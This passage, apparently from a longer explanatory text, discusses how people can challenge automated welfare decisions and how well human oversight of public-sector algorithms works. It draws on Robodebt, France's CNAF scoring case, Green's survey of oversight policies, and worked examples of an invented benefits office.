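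Both refusals would be unlawful in nearly all the legal systems because they lack proper reasons. The official's involvement does not make the licence refusal lawful, but it makes the program's influence harder to prove, as it did for the French benefit claimants. Winning may also achieve little, because an authority that loses only for lack of reasons can often refuse again in a letter that explains the decision properly.

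### Review by another official

A claimant can usually ask the authority to review its own decision before she goes to court. A review is cheaper and quicker, and the reviewer can often correct a decision that is lawful but poor. The Council of Europe says that officials should take no part in an appeal against their own decisions, and that a request for review should suspend the time limit for going to court. It also warns reviewers of fully automated decisions not to accept the machine's result without assessing it thoroughly.

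A new official may defer to the first official's approval as well as to the software's recommendation. In the case of the namesake, both officials might check the tax register, find the same salary and conclude that the software was right.

To avoid this, the office could first give the reviewer the claimant's objection and the documents, without the risk score or the earlier decision. The reviewer would write down what the claimant disputes and how to check it. If the claimant says she never worked at the bakery, the reviewer should ask the bakery for the employee's date of birth instead of consulting the same register again. The reviewer would see the risk score and the earlier decision only afterwards.

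A reviewer also needs information that the first official may not have had. The Council of Europe asks authorities to obtain enough documentation from suppliers to make human review possible, and recommends audits of systems that could significantly affect fundamental rights. If an audit shows that the software often confuses people with the same name, a reviewer will take the claimant's objection more seriously.

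### Taking the decision to court

In court, the claimant has to turn her complaint into a legal ground. What she needs to see depends on the ground.

| What she argues | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The salary is not hers. | The register entry, with the employer and date of birth |
| Nobody heard her before the decision. | The office's letters and a record of her reply |
| Nobody considered her hardship. | The official's note, the log, and figures on how often the office continues payments |
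| The software used an irrelevant or forbidden factor. | The factors and their weights in her case |
| The software misapplies the statute. | Its rules or source code, and test results |
| The system disadvantages a group. | Results for many claimants, broken down by group |

Her own file may be enough for the first two arguments, but the last two concern the whole system. She cannot show from her file alone that the software selects foreigners more often than citizens with similar incomes. Ferrari Zumbini observes that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the injustice became visible only in the overall pattern of decisions.

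France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, gives recipients a risk score to decide whom to check. Fifteen organisations challenged the scoring system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more had joined them by January 2026. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the organisations obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, and sent it to the court. In January 2026 CNAF also published the source code of its current algorithm. An individual recipient contesting a repayment would have had little chance of getting either the study or the code. The Council of Europe encourages collective actions and representation by organisations for this reason.

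Time limits make individual challenges even harder. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations where a time limit left people without a real chance to be heard. In *De Geouffre de la Pradelle v. France*, the authorities notified a man of a decision only after the time for challenging it had run out. In *Jabari v. Turkey*, they refused to examine a woman's asylum claim because she had missed a five-day limit. A benefits office that sends a letter without real reasons may comply with its time limits and still leave the claimant unable to prepare a challenge in time.

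A claimant who sues in time may still lose her home before the court rules. Courts should be able to suspend a decision, especially where money paid later could not undo the harm. In *Rousk v. Sweden*, the authorities sold a man's flat over a tax debt while his appeal was pending, and the European court found that this violated his rights. For someone with no other income, an order to keep paying the benefit until judgment may matter more than a detailed explanation of the algorithm.

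Judges often give authorities some leeway on technical questions and discretionary choices, with good reason. An experienced benefits office may understand hardship better than a judge who sees a few such cases a year. But this reason applies only if the authority used its expertise. When an official has deferred to the software, a court that defers to the official also defers to the software. If the authority's records do not show that anyone used that expertise, the court has less reason to defer.

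Ferrari Zumbini lists five conditions for challenging an algorithmic decision effectively. People must know that they have received one and be able to get the information they need. Judges must have technical competence or expert help, and procedures must accommodate technical evidence while protecting trade secrets. Suitable remedies must also be available. The French rulings suggest that the first condition is often not met, and without it the other four are of little use.

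### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an unlawful system can continue for years while individuals win their cases. From 2016, the government compared benefit records with annual income data from the tax office. If people did not supply their fortnightly earnings, software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was on benefits. The software then calculated a debt for benefits she had been entitled to.

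Before the scheme, officials investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government went from pursuing about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, and he repeated this in later cases. The government did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level, and each decision settled only the individual case. People who appealed could escape their debts, but others continued to receive demands calculated in the same way.

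Madeleine Masterton took the government to the Federal Court in early 2019. The government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide in her case. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, went ahead with a similar case. In November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. It also stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

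When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission uncovered more evidence of what officials knew. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

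The people who challenged their debts early were right, and some got what they asked for. But the government could cancel one person's debt without deciding whether its method was lawful. An office can prevent this by requiring reviewers to record whether an error could affect other people. If so, a senior official should have to correct all affected cases by a fixed date or defend the method in court.

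### Review before the decision or on request

An official can check every recommendation before it takes effect. Alternatively, if the law allows it, a computer can decide and an official can review the cases that people dispute. Suppose 80 of the invented office's 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong. Checking all 1,000 for nine minutes each takes an official 150 hours. If the official catches 25 per cent of the errors, 60 people still wrongly lose their benefit.

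If the computer decides first, all 80 lose their benefit. Suppose 20 of them ask for a review, as do 40 people whose benefit the computer was right to stop. At 45 minutes per case, the official needs 45 hours to review all 60. If the official corrects 18 of the 20 errors, 62 remain. The result is almost the same as before for less than a third of the work, but the 18 people have to live without the money until the review is over.

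The number of errors that remain depends heavily on how many people ask for a review. If 60 of the 80 did so and the official corrected errors at the same rate, only 26 would remain. Clear letters and help with objections could therefore achieve more than another official who checks every file in haste. But some people will not object however good the letter is, because they are ill, do not understand it or assume the office must be right.

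The office could also invite objections before it stops the payment. It would send the adequate letter as a proposal, give people two weeks to object, and have an official review the case of everyone who did. According to Ferrari Zumbini, Austria has a similar safeguard, under which people must be able to suspend an automated procedure before it ends and ask for a human assessment. Inviting objections first protects people's income while they object, and the authority normally has to hear them before an adverse decision anyway.

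If the benefit is €800 a month, the two-week delay would cost about €368,000 a month in payments to the 920 people whose benefit should stop, though the office might recover some of this. But the 54 people who object successfully in time would never lose their income. If the office must consider hardship in every case, an official would still have to look at the other files.

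## What to do when case-by-case checking does not work

Officials may approve most of a system's wrong recommendations even when they have time, complete files and the power to disagree. The authority could respond by adding a second signature or a longer form, but Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that it should first ask whether to use the system at all.

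### A survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They include 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American software that estimates the risk of crime or child neglect. He found three approaches and objects to each.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
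|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does | 20 | Most high-stakes systems already have a person at the end, and an authority can easily add one in name only. |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People who are free to override software often do so when it is right. |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Its ingredients either do not improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. |

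The policies in the last row call for officials to have the authority to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores also led people to give more weight to risk and less to everything else, often without realizing it. In the invented benefits office, software that measures only income could similarly make an official think less about hardship.

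Green concludes from this that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that requiring them to try does harm because it makes faulty systems look safe. His main example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the defendant's risk score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores that may never change a sentence. If they are supposed to improve sentencing, they have to change some sentences, so the court should have examined whether the scores were good enough.

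The same reasoning applies when the benefits office describes its software as mere support. If the recommendations change what officials decide, the office has to show that the changes are improvements. Otherwise, the recommendations only save time.

### Who takes the blame

Human oversight also affects who gets blamed for a mistake. Green describes how the Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the police officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put it into use.

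*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the detective's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a moral crumple zone has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident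 would have been minor without human failures. The designers of the control room attracted much less attention, as did the managers, who had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

An official who stops a claimant's benefit because of a namesake's salary could end up in the same position. If the screen does not show the date of birth attached to the salary, the mistake results from how someone else designed the screen. But an official who had 45 minutes and ignored the claimant's letter does deserve blame, and Green does not want to make officials immune. He wants investigators to ask first whether the authority had any reason to believe its staff could do the job it gave them.

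### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, in which an authority has to justify a high-stakes system before using it, starting with a written report. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they are. For the rest, the authority considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. That trust depends on published tests of accuracy and fairness, open code and training data, and how much harm an error would do.

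| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | Mostly or entirely automated | Mostly or entirely human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | Mostly or entirely human, with the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | Entirely human |

If people and software are to work together, the report would also need to include evidence that they do so successfully. Developers would first run cheap experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system. The authority would also explain how it will keep monitoring the way staff and software work together.

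The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the authority may not use the system until they approve it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments that want surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and must respond to them, and courts can check whether it did.

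### The invented office applies for approval

Suppose the benefits office wants approval for its software under the statute with the hardship clause. Experienced officials first establish the right outcome in 1,000 old files. Other officials then decide the same files under four arrangements, with nobody seeing a file twice. The results might look like this:

| Who decides | Minutes per file | Wrong decisions |
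|---|---|---|
| Software alone | – | 80 |
| Officials without the software | 9 | 60 |
| Officials with the software | 9 | 65 |
| Officials without the software | 25 | 50 |
| Officials with the software | 25 | 25 |

If the office compared only the first and third rows, it could report that human oversight had prevented 15 errors. But the second row shows that hurried officials do at least as well without the software. At 25 minutes per file, officials and software together make half as many mistakes as officials alone, so the office has a good case only for this arrangement. It would need about 2.8 officials instead of one, and the report should include this.

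The trial would take about 1,130 hours, or seven and a half months for one official. That is a lot for a small office, though several offices with the same software could share the work. The trial would still take less time than one official would spend signing 12,000 recommendations in the first year.

At the public review, a claimants' organisation might notice that the old files include hardly anyone who is paid weekly, or ask whether the 25 remaining errors mostly affect one group. The council could approve the system for a year, on condition that the office keeps to 25 minutes and applies again if the supplier changes the software.

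Without the hardship clause, the decision would need little discretion. Even then, the office should make the software compare dates of birth before automating the decision, because the software wrongly takes away 80 incomes in every 1,000 cases, too many for it to be trusted to decide alone.

### Doing without the system, or using less of it

Giving up the system makes sense if officials cannot catch its errors and the developers cannot remove them. Amsterdam, for example, spent several years on Smart Check, software that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city found bias in early tests and revised the model. According to the City of Amsterdam, an employee checked the software's selections during a pilot from April to July 2023. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city scrapped the system.

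Amsterdam was unusually open about its system. When a reporter requested the code and documents in 2023, the city disclosed them immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. At the time, it was still confident that the design was fair. Rotterdam, by contrast, said it had never tested whether its fraud model selected vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam's experience supports Green's demand for evidence before full use, because the city changed its mind after seeing the evidence. But the pilot put real applicants at risk by scoring them.

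A benefits office can still act on overpayments without a model. Hilde Weerts, who researches fairness in algorithms, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Each month, the office could send claimants the income figure it holds for them and ask them to correct it if it is wrong, before debt builds up.

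Agencies can also replace a prediction with better facts. From 2013 Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a machine-learning model to decide whom to investigate, including parents who received a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. In November 2024 journalists found that the model wrongly selected women, low earners, people with foreign backgrounds and people without degrees disproportionately often. It was also bad at finding men and rich people who had committed fraud. The data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports.

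The agency said it stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. It has no plans to use the model again, because employers now send it absence data, which it expects to be fairly accurate. If the data show that a parent was at work on the day in question, an official can ask the parent about it, whereas a high risk score gives them nothing specific to discuss. The data protection authority closed its case in November 2025 because the risks had ended, but stopping the model did not compensate anyone it had wrongly selected in the previous 12 years.

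A system of fixed rules is a good substitute for a learned model when the statute itself lists the criteria, because mistakes in fixed rules are easier to find. But a simple rule can still be unlawful, as Robodebt's was when it estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26.

### Automating only the favourable decisions

An authority can let software decide in people's favour and leave every unfavourable decision to an official. This works best where a mistaken payment is small or recoverable and the software can confirm entitlement from reliable records. In the invented office, a program could drop any recommendation based on a salary record whose date of birth doesn't match the claimant's. Suppose it drops 50 recommendations a month, 40 of them wrong. Forty people keep their benefit without objecting, and officials have only 950 files to check. The other ten wrongly keep benefits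 of €800 each, which costs €8,000 in the first month.

The saving in staff time is modest, because the difficult cases remain. Officials may also start to suspect everyone the program has not cleared, although some of them only have records that it cannot read. The office should therefore tell officials that a file reaches them because the program could not confirm entitlement, and that this is not evidence of fraud.

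### Audits and automatic suspension

Independent auditors can find patterns that are invisible in single files. In Sweden, only outsiders discovered whom the model wrongly selected. But auditors need many cases. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 per cent of women's cases and 6 per cent of men's. Auditors would need about 720 files from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If they checked 100 new files a month, half of them women's, that would take over 14 months, so they should begin with decisions from previous years.

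Audits matter more if someone has to act on them. The office could commit in advance to suspending the software whenever a monthly random sample of 100 recommendations contains 15 or more errors. At the usual error rate of 8 per cent, chance alone would trigger a suspension only about once in six years. If a faulty update doubled the rate to 16 per cent, the office would have a 65 per cent probability of noticing in the first month and 88 per cent by the end of the second.

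During a suspension, payments should continue while officials handle the most urgent files by hand, so the office needs enough trained staff to manage without the software. If the software applies an unlawful rule, such as the wrong income limit for a group of claimants, the office should stop using it for them at once, however few there are, rather than wait until a numerical limit is reached.

### Mistakes that affect thousands of people

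Most duties of good administration, such as giving people a hearing and reasons for a decision, protect one person at a time. This worked well enough when officials decided slowly, because a mistaken practice could harm only a limited number of people before someone challenged it. With software, one choice of data source or threshold can determine thousands of decisions almost at once, and nobody has a right to challenge that choice before it affects them.

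Suppose an update makes the software confuse people who share a name more often, so that 30 more people a month wrongly lose their benefit. If the first successful appeal takes six months, 180 people will have lost their benefit by then, and the appeal will restore it for only one of them. If all 180 appealed, they might overwhelm the reviewers.

This is an argument for duties that do not depend on individual complaints. The law could require an independent body with technical expertise to license a system before an authority uses it, since both the authority and its supplier have reasons to play down problems in their own assessments. People could have a right not to be subject to decisions from an unlicensed system. The law could also require an authority that learns of a possible error to suspend the system, find and compensate everyone affected without waiting for claims, and warn the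 licensing body so that other authorities with the same software can check their systems.

The second group of duties seems easier to justify. Requiring a licence for every spreadsheet would be absurd, and people would dispute which systems are serious enough to need one. But an office that knows its software confused people with the same name in March can search that month's files with far less effort than 30 people would need to each prove the same mistake. Either group would probably require legislation, because della Cananea (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* that most of the countries he compares have relied on non-binding rules instead of legislating systematically.

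### Is Green too pessimistic?

The evidence on human oversight is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions call screeners in Allegheny County who departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones. The later experiment with law students and court files showed that people can do better with software than without it, at least when they can check its quotations.

Better working conditions may also help. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. He doubts that this will be enough, because authorities adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to correct its predictions. His objection is strong where the official has only the information the software used, but much weaker in the case of the namesake. There the official only needs to know from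 the claimant's letter that she never worked at the bakery, which doesn't require predicting overpayments better than the software.

Green's first claim is therefore better understood as placing the burden of proof on the authority, which should assume that checking will fail until tests show otherwise. On that reading, the Allegheny screeners do not contradict his claim, because their county could have presented them as evidence that checking worked.

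He also argues, more radically, that even perfect checking cannot justify an unjust system and may make it harder to abolish. This argument depends on a political judgement about the system's purpose. People who think the state should not score welfare claimants for suspicion at all will still object even if officials catch 95 per cent of the errors.

### When approval becomes a formality

Institutional oversight could fail in the same way as the official's signature. A councillor who receives a 200-page technical report the day before a meeting also lacks the time, context and skills to assess it. The authority writes the report, chooses the tests and can describe a disappointing result as promising. After the council votes, the authority can cite that vote in response to any later complaint.

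The council likewise needs independent experts and a short statement of how many people the system is likely to harm. It also needs to be able to reject the system without losing money already spent, so it should vote before the authority signs a long contract. If a council has approved 50 systems and rejected or changed none, someone should examine whether all 50 were good.

A current British trial is still far from this approach. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a learned model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department has responded to concerns by saying its staff will always make the decisions on the selected cases. This does not answer a complaint about the selection. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of such reviews identify a payment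 error, so roughly four in five people reviewed are being paid correctly.

The department has reason to examine the selection closely. In February 2024 its own assessment of an earlier model found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly reports. For the new trial, it cites its existing safeguards and promises to consider alternatives if the model performs badly. It also wants to keep some criteria secret so that people cannot evade them. That concern is reasonable for the exact weights, but the department can still publish error rates for each group before it decides whether to continue.

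Authorities can also abandon systems without any public procedure. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that the same department had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes by January 2025, including a tool that summarised evidence for letters about disability benefits. The government said that it deliberately keeps such projects short and learns from them. If it published what it learned, other authorities could avoid repeating the failures.

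### Consideration that accuracy cannot replace

Green's tests check whether an arrangement improves decisions, but someone might be owed a person's attention even if it does not. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends this view by appealing to individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice.

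More data would not change this. A model with 500 facts about each claimant divides people into very small groups, but it still gives the same answer to everyone whose 500 facts are the same. Suppose two claimants have identical incomes, rents and debts, but one fell behind with her rent because she was paying for her brother's funeral. The software has no field for this. An official who listens to her can decide whether it matters, even in a way the form's designers did not anticipate.

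Binns sees two difficulties. The first is that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and an official who considers every case afresh may be more generous to people she finds sympathetic. The second is that human judgement may be unevenly distributed. If software sends 200 of 1,000 cases to an official, it also determines which 800 people get no human judgement. The benefits office could reduce this unfairness by letting any claimant ask for an official to consider their case, though people who write persuasive letters would still have an advantage.

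Huq, who would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, could reply that the claimant mainly wants the right answer. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, objects that such arguments assume we know which decision is better. An official who knows every fact about the funeral and the rent may still be unsure whether this hardship is special enough. A programmer usually has to settle that question in advance for everyone, so later decisions may not take the doubt into account. Cox also questions whether people give better explanations, because judges who respond rationally to doubt about what they ought to do will often write reasons that do not fully match how they reached their decision.

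Binns and Cox together give a good reason to keep an official for the hardship clause even if a trial showed no gain in measured accuracy, because the trial's "right" answers would depend on someone's view of what counts as special. That reason applies only to officials who actually consider the hardship. When an official has nine minutes for each of 1,000 files, signing the letter does not give individual justice to the claimant who paid for the funeral.
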